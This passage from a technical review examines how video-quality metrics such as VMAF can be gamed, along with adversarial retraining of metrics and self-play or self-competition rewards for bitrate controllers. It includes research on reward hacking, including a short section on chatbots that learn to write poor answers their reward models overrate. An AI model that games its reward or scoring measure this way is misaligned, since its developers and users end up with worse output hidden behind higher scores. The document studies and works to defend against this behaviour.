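In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger search, using 618 videos that included professional footage, amateur clips and computer-generated scenes. They tested sharpening, several contrast adjustments and tone mapping, which remaps brightness so that detail shows in both dark and bright areas. For most adjustments, they used a genetic algorithm to search for the best settings based on the first ten frames of each video.

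The most effective adjustment was a form of histogram equalisation that treats small areas of the frame separately and limits how much contrast it adds. Its median gain in score was 50.2 per cent, and a quarter of the videos gained 86.8 per cent or more. The largest gain was 218.8 per cent, which put that video's score above 300, when an exact copy scores about 100. Even plain equalisation, which has no settings to tune, raised the scores of a quarter of the videos by at least 37.9 per cent.

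The gains stayed at about the same level after compression and were generally larger at high bitrates. The team tested this by extending the clips to 300 frames and compressing them with x265, a common encoder, at five bitrates from 2 to 10 megabits per second.

They then showed 114 people pairs of versions of six videos and collected 1,584 answers. When a pair included the original, viewers chose it 58.3 per cent of the time, although the adjustments had raised VMAF by 46 per cent on average. The researchers conclude that viewers mostly couldn't tell the versions apart. But a figure close to half can also come from combining results for versions that people liked and versions they disliked, and the rankings suggest that this happened here.

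Viewers ranked one kind of tone mapping above everything else, including the original. A combination of sharpening and gamma correction, which changes the brightness of mid-tones, came last. Yet both raised VMAF by nearly the same amount, an average of 37.0 points for the tone mapping and 34.6 for the combination.

Whether the tone mapping counts as gaming depends on the true objective. If a streaming service wants viewers to like the picture, the score rightly increased. If it wants to show a film as its makers intended, an altered picture should score lower, however attractive it is. Siniukov and colleagues recommend measuring similarity to the original as well as asking viewers, because people tend to choose the prettier picture.

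Quality scores can diverge far more from viewers' judgments when a neural network makes the adjustments. In *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022) trained small networks, each optimized for one of four quality metrics, to alter images before JPEG compression. They asked 531 people to choose between compressed images with and without the alteration.

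| Metric under attack | Altered image scored higher | People chose altered image |
|---|---|---|
| VIF | 76.3% | 1.3% |
| LPIPS | 90.0% | 32.2% |
| DISTS | 73.8% | 22.4% |
| HaarPSI | 57.5% | 17.9% |

VMAF uses VIF, the worst case, as one of its features. LPIPS and DISTS compare images with neural networks, while HaarPSI and VIF are hand-designed formulas, so the weakness isn't confined to learned metrics.

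Some encoders already include adjustments of this kind. The AV1 encoder libaom has an option to tune its output for VMAF. Siniukov and colleagues cite its developers' finding that, at equal VMAF, altering the picture before compression cut the bitrate by 37.91 per cent, while changing only how the encoder allocates bits cut it by 4.69 per cent. Most of the apparent saving therefore came from changing the picture rather than compressing it better. SVT-AV1, another AV1 encoder, has added a VMAF mode that relies partly on sharpening. According to StreamingMeme's *SVT-AV1 adds VMAF tuning without runtime VMAF evaluation*, this mode doesn't need to run VMAF while encoding.

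Sharpening can distort the reward of an adaptive bitrate controller that uses VMAF, even though the controller can't sharpen video itself. If the encoder sharpens every version and this raises VMAF more at high bitrates, the score gap between the low and high versions widens. The controller would then risk more stalls to get the high version, even if viewers saw no extra benefit from the sharpening.

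### What Netflix's patch removed

In July 2020 Netflix added a mode called VMAF NEG, for "no enhancement gain", intended for codec comparisons, where a codec should be scored on its compression and not on adjustments made before or after it. Streaming Learning Center's *Netflix Addresses VMAF Hackability with New Model* traces the problem to two VMAF features, VIF and the detail loss metric, which respond too strongly to enhancement. NEG limits how much enhancement can raise their scores.

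The NEG patch works against the simplest tricks. Fora Soft, a video software company, reports measurements by Netflix's Zhi Li in which an AV1 video tuned for VMAF scored about 105, compared with 95.1 for an ordinary encode. Under NEG, the tuned video scored no higher than the ordinary one. But NEG typically lowers scores by 1 to 3 points even when nobody has enhanced the picture.

Siniukov and colleagues found that NEG reduced the gains without eliminating them. Sharpening combined with gamma correction raised the NEG score by an average of 5.93 per cent and by up to 23.6 per cent, with gains above 5 per cent on 15 of 22 videos. The team did not report a separate viewer test for the videos tuned to NEG, but viewers in their main comparison had ranked this combination last.

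Training a learned codec on NEG is a much harder test than those searches, because the codec has millions of settings and the searches adjusted only a few. In *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG*, Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026) retrained either the encoder, which compresses the picture, or the decoder, which reconstructs it, in three learned image codecs. They kept the bitrate within 1 per cent of its original level and measured PSNR, which falls as the squared pixel error rises. The table shows the results for one codec, Cheng2020.

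| Part retrained | Training target for picture quality | NEG score | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Original codec | 79.78 | 31.55 |
| Encoder | NEG alone | 82.83 | 29.22 |
| Decoder | NEG alone | 85.10 | 13.86 |
| Encoder | 80% NEG, 20% other measures | 82.67 | 30.93 |
| Decoder | 80% NEG, 20% other measures | 81.82 | 31.09 |

Training the decoder on NEG alone produced the highest NEG score and by far the worst match to the original. PSNR fell by 17.7 decibels, which means the squared error grew nearly 60-fold. Horizontal lines covered the pictures, and ripples appeared around edges. The other two codecs also gained NEG points while their PSNR fell sharply, and their decoders added a fine checkerboard pattern to the image.

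Retraining the encoder did less damage, plausibly because the encoder can only change the data it sends, while the decoder produces the final image. Most of the damage came from the decoder's last few layers. Retraining only Cheng2020's final layer, which has about 10,000 parameters, lowered PSNR by 8 decibels after one pass through the training images.

Fingscheidt and colleagues prevented the collapse by training on a mixture:

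loss = R + λ [α · MSE + β · (1 − MS-SSIM) + γ · (100 − NEG)]

R is the bitrate, MSE is the mean squared pixel error, and MS-SSIM is a version of SSIM that compares pictures at several levels of detail. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1, after a rescaling that gives the three measures similar ranges, and λ sets how much picture quality counts relative to bitrate. Lines and checkerboards that raise NEG also raise the squared error, so they are much less likely to lower the mixed loss. Even with 80 per cent of the weight on NEG, the decoder in the table lost only half a decibel of PSNR.

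This remedy doesn't require knowing the exploit in advance, but an alteration that raises NEG and barely affects the other two measures would still get through. The team judged success by the same three measures and its own inspection of sample pictures, which is weaker evidence than a viewer test.

Testing a trained system on a metric it was not trained on is an easy precaution. For example, MuZero, a learned controller for video compression, improved less on VMAF than on the metric it was trained on. Siniukov and colleagues found that PSNR and SSIM best exposed attacks on other metrics, though they warn that a future attack could raise every metric at once.

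Netflix released VMAF v1, a new generation of the program, in June 2026. According to Bampis and colleagues, the old version tended to favour high resolutions at low bitrates because its detail feature was not sensitive enough to distracting artefacts such as blockiness. They added a feature that measures what compression adds to the picture as well as what it removes. Fora Soft's *VMAF explained* lists NEG, colour and banding (visible steps in smooth areas such as skies) as built into v1, and warns against mixing scores from the two generations. Netflix added models for high-dynamic-range video in October.

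The new feature might penalise the lines and checkerboards that learned decoders produced. Siniukov's and Fingscheidt's teams both tested before v1 came out, so their figures don't measure how much of the weakness remains.

### Retraining a score on what fools it

NEG closes a weakness that engineers had identified and understood. Adversarial training automates the search for weaknesses. An attack finds pictures that the metric scores too highly, the metric retrains on them with suitable ratings, and the cycle repeats. Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026), in *BiRQA*, write the standard version as

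min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L( f(x + δ), y ) ], with every part of δ no larger than ε

Here f is the metric, θ is its adjustable numbers, x is a distorted image, y is the rating people gave it, and L measures the error in the predicted rating. The attack chooses δ, a small change to the image, to make the error as large as possible. Training then adjusts θ to reduce that error. In the experiments ε, the limit on δ, was 8/255, so the attack could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack took ten small steps, using the metric's own calculations to choose the direction that would increase the error most at each step.

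Adding some noise to a photograph of a cat doesn't change its object label, but it slightly lowers the picture's quality, so the old rating y is now slightly too high. Training on the old rating teaches the metric to ignore damage that people might see. Collecting new ratings in every round would be far too slow, so researchers estimate the correction. One approach lowers the rating according to how much the picture has changed, as measured by another metric such as SSIM. The new ratings then don't reflect any damage that the other metric fails to detect.

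Gushchin and colleagues leave half of each training batch unattacked and use those images as anchors for the attacked ones, instead of giving the attacked images exact ratings. Suppose people rated three images 6.0, 6.2 and 6.4, and the attack alters the middle one. Training then penalizes the metric only if it scores the altered image above the 6.4 image or below the 6.0 one. This assumes that the alteration is invisible or nearly so.

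The team also proves that the largest error in a batch can't exceed the sum of the error on the anchors, the largest gap in ratings between an attacked image and the anchors on either side, and the worst remaining violation of the ordering. If these are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.1 on a ten-point scale, the limit is 0.45 points. The guarantee depends on keeping the ordering violations small, so it doesn't cover a new attack that causes larger ones.

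They tested the method on three image metrics, including their own, BiRQA. The table shows rank correlations with human ratings, where 1 means the metric orders the images as people do and a value near 0 means there is no relation. All the training used the same ten-step attack, which is not one of the four in the table.

| Training of BiRQA | No attack | FGSM | C&W | AutoAttack | FACPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
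| Ordinary | 0.954 | 0.568 | 0.295 | 0.350 | 0.503 |
| Adversarial, old ratings | 0.902 | 0.571 | 0.291 | 0.357 | 0.502 |
| Adversarial, adjusted ratings | 0.907 | 0.801 | 0.573 | 0.560 | 0.788 |
| Adversarial, anchors | 0.941 | 0.832 | 0.610 | 0.597 | 0.813 |

Adversarial training with the old ratings lowered agreement with people and gave almost no protection. Adjusting the ratings accounted for most of the improvement, and anchors restored much of the lost agreement. For the other two metrics, LPIPS and TOPIQ, anchored training lowered correlation on unattacked images by about 0.03 and gave similar protection.

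The hardened metric is still far from safe. AutoAttack, which combines several methods, lowers its correlation from 0.941 to 0.597. All four attacks changed pixels by at most 8 steps, the same limit used in training, and a summary score in the same tests covered changes of up to 10 steps. The contrast adjustments that fooled VMAF can change pixels by much more, so these results don't show whether a metric hardened this way would resist them.

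Attackers may also know about a defence and plan around it. In *Guardians of Image Quality*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2024) tested 25 defences against 14 attacks on metrics that score an image without seeing the original. Many of the defences clean up the image before the metric scores it and leave the metric unchanged. Without any defence, the attacks reduced the metrics' average correlation with human ratings from 0.748 to 0.453. Flipping the image left to right raised it to 0.710, because the attacker had tuned the noise to the unflipped picture. When the attack accounted for the flip, the correlation fell to 0.356. A form of JPEG compression held up better, at 0.651.

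In the same benchmark, no defence worked in every situation. Adversarial training, applied to two of the metrics, worked best when the ratings were adjusted with SSIM and the training attack was limited to changes of 2 steps. Larger changes reduced general robustness but improved agreement with people on ordinary images. Methods that score many noisy copies of an image and combine the results reached correlations of up to 0.76 under attack, but they require much more computing, and the team tested them on only ten images per attack.

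*Stable VMAF* (Lavrushkin, Khrebtov and colleagues, 2025) describes a replacement for VMAF. The team developed two attacks, which raised the original score by averages of 9.27 and 6.86 points, and used them to create training data. The replacement resisted attacks better than both VMAF and NEG. Its scores also matched viewers' judgements up to 5 per cent better, so hardening a metric doesn't always make it less accurate. But the team also added new features and replaced the regression with a neural network, and either change could account for the better match.

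A more direct test for reward hacking would be to train a codec on the hardened metric and show viewers the result. Some earlier work alternates between training a codec and a quality network. In a method described by Fingscheidt and colleagues, the network learns to imitate VMAF and keeps updating so that the codec can't exploit errors in the imitation, but any fault in VMAF itself remains in the training target.

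Researchers have tried the direct test with language models. Developers train chatbots partly on a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer, and a chatbot can learn to write poor answers that this network scores highly. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a separate model, the adversary, to write such answers. It found them even for Nemotron, Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter reward model. The team added these answers to the reward model's training data, then trained chatbots on the hardened version. Training was more stable than with an ordinary reward model and produced better chatbots. However, the chatbot's own training also searches for high-scoring answers, so it can find exploits that the adversary missed.

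## Does self-play remove the need for a hand-built reward?

Even with a metric that could not be gamed, designers would still have to decide how much picture quality is worth one second of stalling. Self-play can avoid that decision by rewarding the controller for winning contests. Researchers have trained streaming controllers this way. They have also trained a video encoder by a closely related method, though its most successful version reintroduced a trade-off weight.

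### Two networks and a rule

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Tiyuntsong*, were the first to use self-play for adaptive bitrate control. They trained Pensieve for about seven days with its default settings and found that it fetched the lowest bitrate until the buffer was large enough, then the highest. This earned a high QoE score, but they considered it a trick that broke the basic rules of streaming. They argued that this happens because different strategies can earn the same weighted sum, so maximising the sum doesn't determine which one a controller learns.

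Tiyuntsong trains two neural networks at once. Both stream the same video over the same network trace, and a rule picks the winner, which gets a reward of 1. The loser gets 0. A session wins if it has less rebuffering and a bitrate at least as high, or equal rebuffering and a higher bitrate. If the session with the higher bitrate also rebuffered more, the rule divides each session's rebuffering time by its bitrate, and the lower result wins. If the sessions tie, the one with smaller changes in bitrate wins.

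Dividing stall time by bitrate trades one off against the other, even without an explicit weight. Suppose one session averages 1 megabit per second (Mbps) and stalls for 2 seconds, while another averages 2 Mbps and stalls for 3. The ratios are 2 and 1.5, and the lower one wins, so the second session beats the first. Doubling the bitrate makes up for any increase in stall time short of doubling. A session that never stalls has a ratio of zero and always beats one that does.

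The two networks also have to stay evenly matched, because a network that wins or loses every time learns little about which of its decisions mattered. Tiyuntsong therefore adjusts how fast each one learns. If one network wins 90 per cent of the contests, the other takes learning steps more than ten times as large.

On traces from a dataset kept for testing, Tiyuntsong beat existing algorithms in 62 to 100 per cent of contests, depending on the opponent. Its average bitrate was 3.19 per cent higher than that of DynamicDash, a hand-written controller, and it rebuffered 4.92 per cent less. Pensieve had by far the best QoE score but did worse on some individual measures, including average bitrate. This could be a sign of reward hacking, but a controller can also earn a higher score at a lower bitrate by stalling less or changing quality less often.

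Tiyuntsong included another new component, a pair of networks that summarise a session's history and learn to recognise the summaries of winning sessions. Huang and colleagues found that it improved performance considerably, so self-play alone doesn't explain the system's results.

### Sixteen attempts at one video

Tiyuntsong's two networks each learn only from their own sessions. Huang and colleagues later concluded that this wastes data and sometimes leaves training stuck on a mediocre strategy. Their next system, Zwei, has a single policy and compares 16 of its attempts in pairs. The comparison favors less rebuffering first and higher bitrate second. The attempts differ because the policy samples each bitrate from its current probabilities.

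Let oᵢⱼ be +1 if attempt i beats attempt j, −1 if it loses and 0 for a draw. The win rate of attempt i is

rᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ oᵢⱼ

Losses count against wins, so this number can be negative. Training makes an attempt's decisions more likely if its win rate was higher than a second network predicted, and less likely if it was lower. The training algorithm also removes the incentive to change a decision's probability by more than 20 per cent in one update, which keeps a few lucky attempts from changing the policy too much.

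This invented example uses four attempts instead of 16. The last column shows the weighted score over 48 chunks, with Pensieve's penalty of 4.3 points per second of stalling but without the penalty for bitrate changes.

| Attempt | Bitrate (Mbps) | Rebuffering (seconds) | Beats | Win rate | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0 | C, D | +0.25 | 57.6 |
| B | 1.5 | 0 | A, C, D | +0.75 | 72.0 |
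| C | 2.0 | 3 | none | −0.75 | 83.1 |
| D | 1.8 | 1 | C | −0.25 | 82.1 |

Zwei would make B's decisions more likely, while training on the weighted score would favour C.

The drawback is that a win rate ignores how much an attempt wins or loses by. Attempt C would still get −0.75 if it stalled for 30 seconds instead of 3. This affects how the controller learns to handle risk, because training averages wins over many traces.

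Suppose the buffer is nearly empty and the controller must choose between 1.2 and 1.8 Mbps for one chunk, with everything else in the session equal. On one trace in five, the connection then drops and the higher bitrate adds 2 seconds of stalling. The controller can't tell beforehand which trace it is on. Under the weighted score, the higher bitrate gains 0.6 points but loses an average of 1.72 to the extra stalling, so the lower bitrate is better. In the contest, however, an attempt that picks the higher bitrate beats one that picks the lower on four traces out of five.

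The rule gives stalls priority on each trace, but a controller can still raise its average win rate by stalling on a few traces and winning on bitrate on the rest. In this example, training on the contest leads the controller to risk stalls that it would have avoided if trained on the weighted score.

### How well did Zwei do?

The win rates of the 16 attempts always add up to zero, so the average reward stays at zero even if the policy improves. Huang and colleagues instead measured progress against other algorithms with Elo ratings, a chess system in which the loser of each game passes points to the winner. They report that Zwei's rating was 36.38 per cent higher than Pensieve's on high-definition video and 32.24 per cent higher on 4K video. On 4K, they also report a 10.46 per cent higher bitrate and 56.52 per cent less rebuffering, apparently compared with Pensieve, which came second.

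Percentages of an Elo rating mean little because only the differences between ratings matter, and every algorithm starts at an arbitrary 1,000 points. Starting them all at 2,000 would shrink Zwei's percentage lead without changing any results.

A more serious problem is that Zwei had trained on the rule that decided these games, while its opponents had been built for other goals. Zwei's high rating shows that it learned to satisfy its rule, just as Pensieve's high QoE score shows that it learned to satisfy its formula, but neither result shows that viewers would be happier.

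The separate bitrate and stall figures for the team's 142 recorded trips allow a fairer check on high-definition video:

| | Zwei | Pensieve |
|---|---|---|
| Trips with the higher bitrate | 139 | 2 |
| Trips with a stall | 15 | 17 |
| Trips where only this controller stalled | 9 | 11 |
| Total stalling (seconds) | 45.7 | 57.2 |

Zwei has a clear advantage over Pensieve in bitrate, but its advantage in stalling depends on a single car trip, during which Pensieve stalled for 12.7 seconds and Zwei did not stall. Without that trip, Zwei stalled slightly longer in total, even though its rule put avoiding stalls first.

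On "ferry 19", the worst of the nine trips where only Zwei stalled, Zwei froze for 7.1 seconds and averaged 864 kilobits per second (kbps) against Pensieve's 827. With Pensieve's penalty, the stall subtracts about 30 points and the extra bitrate adds less than 2, so the stall was a mistake under both the weighted score and the ranked rule.

Zwei had the higher bitrate on all nine of those trips. This pattern would appear if the controller had learned to sacrifice a few contests and win the rest on bitrate, but also if it sometimes misjudged the network. The published results are not enough to tell which happened.

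### Changing the rule

The 2020 rule ignored changes in quality, which Huang and colleagues considered negligible in practice. They also left these changes out of the QoE score they used for comparison. But viewers might be bothered by a picture that keeps switching between sharp and blurry.

In *Zwei*, a longer journal version of the work, Huang, Zhang and Sun (2021) trained another copy on a rule that ranks less rebuffering first, smaller changes in bitrate second and higher bitrate third. The table shows the percentage of sessions each copy won under its own rule.

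| Opponent | Rule without quality changes | Rule with quality changes |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput rule | 91.6 | 76.1 |
| BOLA, a buffer-based rule | 97.9 | 83.8 |
| HYB, which uses throughput and buffer | 87.3 | 86.6 |
| RobustMPC, a cautious planner | 91.6 | 52.8 |
| Pensieve | 89.4 | 69.7 |

Zwei's large lead over RobustMPC almost disappears under the second rule, which counts changes in quality. Pensieve also does better under this rule, plausibly because its training penalised changes in bitrate. It had given up some bitrate for steadiness, which the first rule did not reward.

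In another experiment, the session with the higher QoE score won. This rule restores all of Pensieve's weights, but Zwei still averaged 0.975 points per chunk to Pensieve's 0.925. Part of Zwei's advantage must come from something other than discarding the weights. Zwei compares attempts on the same trace, so a win reflects better decisions rather than a better connection, and it uses a newer training algorithm. The comparison also used a copy of Pensieve that its designers had already trained on traces they chose. Training Zwei's network on the weighted score, with the same algorithm and traces, would show how much the contest between attempts contributes.

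A third version used VMAF instead of bitrate. Zwei's average VMAF score was 2.21 per cent higher than Comyco's, a controller built around VMAF, and Zwei rebuffered for 6 milliseconds longer on average. The contest therefore works with several measures, but it doesn't enable the controller to detect when one of them is faulty.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that training Zwei on a live service isn't practical, because it needs 16 attempts under the same conditions and a real connection never repeats. Their modified version, Zwei+, compares sessions from different traces when the average and variability of throughput nearly match. Zwei+ took more than 24 hours to train, about six times as long as Zwei. In simulation, it rebuffered 52 per cent less than Pensieve and had a 6.5 per cent higher bitrate. When the team removed the check for similar traces, training failed to produce a good policy,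 presumably because connection quality then determined which sessions won.

### Mistakes in the rule

A comparison rule is a specification of what the designer wants, and it can be wrong in the same ways as a formula. The rule in the 2020 paper, as printed, works like this:

1. If two attempts have nearly equal rebuffering or nearly equal bitrates, pick the winner at random.
2. Otherwise, if they have nearly equal rebuffering, the higher bitrate wins.
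3. Otherwise, the attempt with less rebuffering wins.

Step 2 can never apply, because step 1 already covers every pair whose rebuffering is nearly equal. Bitrate therefore never decides a contest, and a controller trained on this rule would have no reason to choose anything above the lowest quality. Zwei's bitrates were high, so the program the team ran almost certainly used a different rule, most likely with "and" instead of "or" in step 1.

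The journal version keeps the "or" and calls the result a draw, although its text describes a draw as a case where both measures are close. It also measures closeness by dividing the difference in rebuffering time by the smaller of the two times. The smaller time is zero whenever either attempt never stalls, so the printed formula is undefined in the most common case. These are probably misprints, but a controller built from the printed rules could ignore picture quality, and its win rate would not reveal this.

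The order of the measures can also cause problems. Huang and colleagues also used Zwei to divide live-stream viewers among several delivery networks with different prices. The printed rule ranks low stalling first and low cost second, but the discussion of the results puts low cost first. Any saving would justify extra stalling if cost came first, but no saving would under the printed rule. Zwei cut costs by 22 per cent and stalling by over 6.5 per cent compared with an earlier learned scheduler, which would count as a success under either order.

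If applied literally, the rule that ranks quality changes above bitrate favors a session that plays at the lowest bitrate throughout over any session that improves the picture even once, provided neither stalls. Zwei did not learn to do this and had the highest bitrate in that test, so either the rule actually used was less strict than its description or training never produced this strategy.

Treating near-ties as equal can make a rule go round in circles. Suppose rebuffering times within 1 second of each other count as equal, and consider these attempts:

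- **A:** no rebuffering, 1.0 Mbps
- **B:** 0.8 seconds of rebuffering, 1.3 Mbps
- **C:** 1.6 seconds of rebuffering, 1.6 Mbps

B beats A and C beats B on bitrate, but A beats C on rebuffering. Each attempt has one win and one loss, which cancel out, so all three win rates are zero and training has no information about which is best. Huang and colleagues discuss such cycles and set the tolerance at 1 per cent to keep them rare.

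When a rule has no cycles, it puts the attempts in order from worst to best. Any such order can also be written as a score, by giving higher numbers to better attempts. The journal version uses this fact in its mathematics, where a rating f(T) for each attempt T satisfies

φ(Tᵤ, Tᵥ) = f(Tᵤ) − f(Tᵥ)

and φ is positive when Tᵤ wins. So a consistent rule already contains a scoring function. The designer is spared from writing it out as a number, but the preferences behind it are still the designer's own.

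### An encoder that competes with its own record

When a streaming service compresses a video, the encoder has to spread a limited number of bits over the frames. If a clip begins with someone talking and ends with sports highlights, using too many bits on the first half leaves the second half blurry. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, trained a controller to allocate bits inside libvpx, an open-source encoder for the VP9 video format. The controller chooses a number from 0 to 255 for each frame, and lower numbers preserve more detail but use more bits. The goal is the best picture that doesn't exceed a target bitrate for the whole clip.

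The controller uses MuZero, DeepMind's algorithm for learning games such as chess and Go. MuZero learns to predict the consequences of its moves and searches ahead for good ones. Video compression has no winner, unlike a game, so the team had the controller compete against its own past results.

For each combination of video and target bitrate, the training program keeps a moving average of picture quality, P̄, and of overshoot, Ō. Overshoot is the actual bitrate minus the target. A new attempt with quality P and overshoot O then receives one of two rewards:

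- **If O and Ō are both zero or below,** the attempt earns +1 for higher quality than the record and −1 for lower quality.
- **Otherwise,** it earns +1 for less overshoot than the record and −1 for more, with any bitrate under the target counting as no overshoot.

Suppose the target is 512 kbps and the record is within it. An attempt that uses 530 kbps gets −1, however good its picture is. If the record were 30 kbps over the target, the same attempt would get +1 because it is only 18 kbps over. The bitrate limit always takes priority over picture quality, and the record becomes harder to beat as the controller improves. In the published procedure, each update gives the newest attempt 90 per cent of the weight, so the record mostly reflects the previous result.

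This method suits compression because an encoder can process the same video again under identical conditions. But every video must go through the encoder several times at each target bitrate before its record is a useful opponent. Mandhane and colleagues trained on 20,000 clips at five target bitrates, and they warn that the method might not scale well to much larger collections.

### Why a price on bits failed

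The standard way to handle a limit is to charge for exceeding it. This method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, maximises

quality − λ × (bitrate − target)

The multiplier λ is the penalty for each kilobit the controller uses. Training raises λ when the controller exceeds the limit and lowers it when the controller uses less than the limit.

The right bitrate penalty differs from one video to another. Suppose an extra 100 kbps would improve a quiet interview by 0.2 decibels and a football match by 1 decibel. A penalty of 0.005 decibels per kbps would subtract 0.5 decibels from the reward for those 100 kbps. The controller would then use too few bits on the interview and too many on the match. Each video needs its own penalty, which also changes with the target bitrate.

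To test this, the team trained a version of MuZero with one adjustable penalty. It exceeded the limit in 26 per cent of test cases, nearly always by more than 5 per cent of the target. It came within 5 per cent of the target in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, so most of the time it left much of its budget unused. The team also had to search through many settings to find a stable version.

This is good evidence that a single penalty weight works badly here, but it doesn't rule out the whole approach. Mandhane and colleagues tested only one version, and a controller whose penalty weight depended on the video might have done much better. They also show that their own reward is equivalent to a Lagrange method with the multiplier (the penalty weight) fixed at 1. A fixed multiplier works there because the reward reduces quality and overshoot to "better" or "worse" before combining them, which puts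 every video on the same scale.

### Measuring the savings

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) was the controller's measure of picture quality. Its formula is

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixels of the original and the compressed video. Halving the squared error adds about 3 decibels.

Even with a formula as simple as PSNR, the designer has to choose how to average the error. Suppose an uneven encoding has a squared error of 20 in the first half of a clip and 180 in the second, while an even encoding has 95 throughout. If PSNR is calculated from the average error over the whole clip, the even encoding scores higher, at 28.4 decibels to 28.1. If it is calculated for each half and then averaged, the uneven encoding scores higher, at 30.3 to 28.4. The MuZero controller often gave up quality in simple frames to improve difficult ones, which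 raises PSNR when it is calculated over the whole clip.

Two encoders are hard to compare when they differ in both bitrate and quality, so engineers use the Bjøntegaard-delta rate, or BD-rate, to reduce the comparison to one number. They encode a clip at several bitrates with each encoder and plot quality against bitrate. They then average the percentage difference in bitrate at equal quality, over the range of quality that both encoders reach. If one encoder needs 500 kbps to reach 36 decibels and the other needs 470, the second saves 6 per cent at that quality.

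The test used 3,062 five-second clips and nine target bitrates from 256 to 768 kbps. The middle columns show the change in bitrate compared with libvpx's own controller, so negative numbers are savings.

| Controller | At equal PSNR | At equal SSIM | At equal VMAF | Cases over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libvpx | – | – | – | 64.0% |
| MuZero with a Lagrange price | +256.37% | +41.44% | +195.12% | 25.8% |
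| MuZero with self-competition | −4.72% | −3.68% | −0.53% | 20.3% |
| Augmented MuZero | −6.28% | −5.11% | −1.88% | 16.1% |

Both self-competing controllers used fewer bits than libvpx for equal quality on all three measures, and exceeded the limit much less often. They saved most at equal PSNR, the measure they had trained on. The augmented controller's saving fell from 6.28 per cent at equal PSNR to 1.88 per cent at equal VMAF, and the basic controller's almost disappeared.

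If VMAF matches what viewers see more closely than PSNR does, most of the improvement in PSNR was of little use to them. But VMAF scores can also be misleading, and the team did not ask viewers to rate the clips. Either way, the smaller gain in VMAF isn't reward hacking, because the controller still scored slightly better on VMAF than the one it replaced.

YouTube later used the system on part of its live traffic. DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average 4 per cent reduction in bitrate over a large and varied set of videos. This is good evidence that the controller works on videos it never trained on, but weaker evidence about picture quality, because the announcement does not name the measure behind the 4 per cent figure and reports no viewer ratings.

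### The return of the weights

The augmented controller did better than the basic one partly because its designers restored an exchange rate. The basic controller gains nothing from using fewer bits once it is under the limit, so it tends to spend its whole budget. Mandhane and colleagues therefore replaced quality in the contest with

PSNR − 0.005 × overshoot

Overshoot is negative when the bitrate is below the target, so saving 100 kbps now counts as much as gaining 0.5 decibels. The team chose 0.005 because it is roughly the average slope of VP9's quality-bitrate curve, and small changes to it made little difference. With this weight, the bitrate saving at equal PSNR rose from 4.72 to 6.28 per cent. The controller landed within 5 per cent of the target bitrate in 70 per cent of cases, down from 84 per cent, as expected if it had stopped using bits that added little quality.

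A ranked rule works well for a limit, where going over is unacceptable and staying further below has no value. It works less well when the designer cares about both quantities throughout their range, as with bitrate and stalling. A designer who wants a compromise has to specify it with a weight, a ratio like Tiyuntsong's, or a tolerance for near-ties.

Later researchers have returned to numerical scores. The lead researcher behind Tiyuntsong and Zwei went on to develop Jade, which learns a score from the order of viewers' ratings. In compression, Cong, Shi and colleagues, in *Reinforced Rate Control for Neural Video Compression via Inter-Frame Rate-Distortion Awareness*, a paper from 2026, use a weighted sum to train a controller for codecs built from neural networks. After each frame, the reward is

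−(δ × distortion + η × |remaining bits| / target bits)

Here δ and η are weights that training periodically adjusts based on results from separate validation videos. On the final frame, η becomes large to enforce the bitrate target. Cong and colleagues argue that a reward given only at the end of a video provides the controller with too little guidance about individual frames. This objection applies to a single win or loss for a whole clip.

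Their controller missed the target bitrate by an average of 1.20 per cent and saved up to 13.45 per cent of the bits at typical settings. This shows that a controller trained with a weighted reward can meet a bitrate target accurately if the weights adapt during training. The team compared their controller with other methods for neural codecs but not with self-competition, so it's unclear which kind of reward is better.

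Self-competition makes it easier for a designer to drop the reward's weights than its measures. Mandhane and colleagues suggest replacing PSNR with VMAF in future versions, which would need no new weights. The controller would earn +1 whenever it raised VMAF within the bitrate limit, even if it did so by exploiting an error in VMAF. For example, it could move bits to the frames where VMAF overrates the improvement. It couldn't exploit VMAF by sharpening the picture or raising the contrast, because it only decides how heavily to compress each frame.

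## Does training on adversarially chosen network conditions help?

Unlike self-play, adversarial traces usually make the network conditions harder without changing the reward. Retraining on these traces has improved several controllers on difficult networks but made some of them worse on ordinary ones. The networking studies measure success by the controllers' own rewards or parts of those rewards, so they can't show whether users get better service.

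### Training against an opponent

The method comes from simulated robotics. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained robots to walk, hop and swim while a second neural network, the adversary, pushed them off balance. It could push on a one-legged robot's foot, for example. At every step, the adversary's reward was the robot's reward with the sign reversed. The objective is

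max over π of [ min over ν of J(π, R̃, ν) ]

π is the robot's policy, ν is the adversary's, and J is the proxy return that π earns while ν interferes. The inner part finds the most damaging opponent for a given policy, and the outer part finds the policy that does best against its own worst opponent.

Researchers still use this formulation. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) notes that such a game always has an equilibrium if it has finitely many states and actions. At an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. But *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) points out that finding an equilibrium can be prohibitively hard with deep neural networks.

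Pinto and colleagues approximated the equilibrium by training the robot against a fixed adversary, then training the adversary against the fixed robot, and repeating the cycle. The robot would have learned to resist only one pattern of pushes if the adversary had never changed. They also capped the adversary's force, because the robot can't learn from an adversary that always wins.

The researchers trained 50 policies for each task from different random starting points. In four of the five tasks, the robots trained against an adversary earned more reward on average than ordinarily trained ones, even when tested without disturbances. The fifth task, balancing a pole, was easy enough for both methods. The adversarially trained robots also coped better with changes in mass and friction.

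### Difficult conditions and hopeless ones

On a network, an adversary can minimise the reward by cutting the bandwidth to zero, which teaches a controller nothing. This invented example shows the problem with two controllers and three traces:

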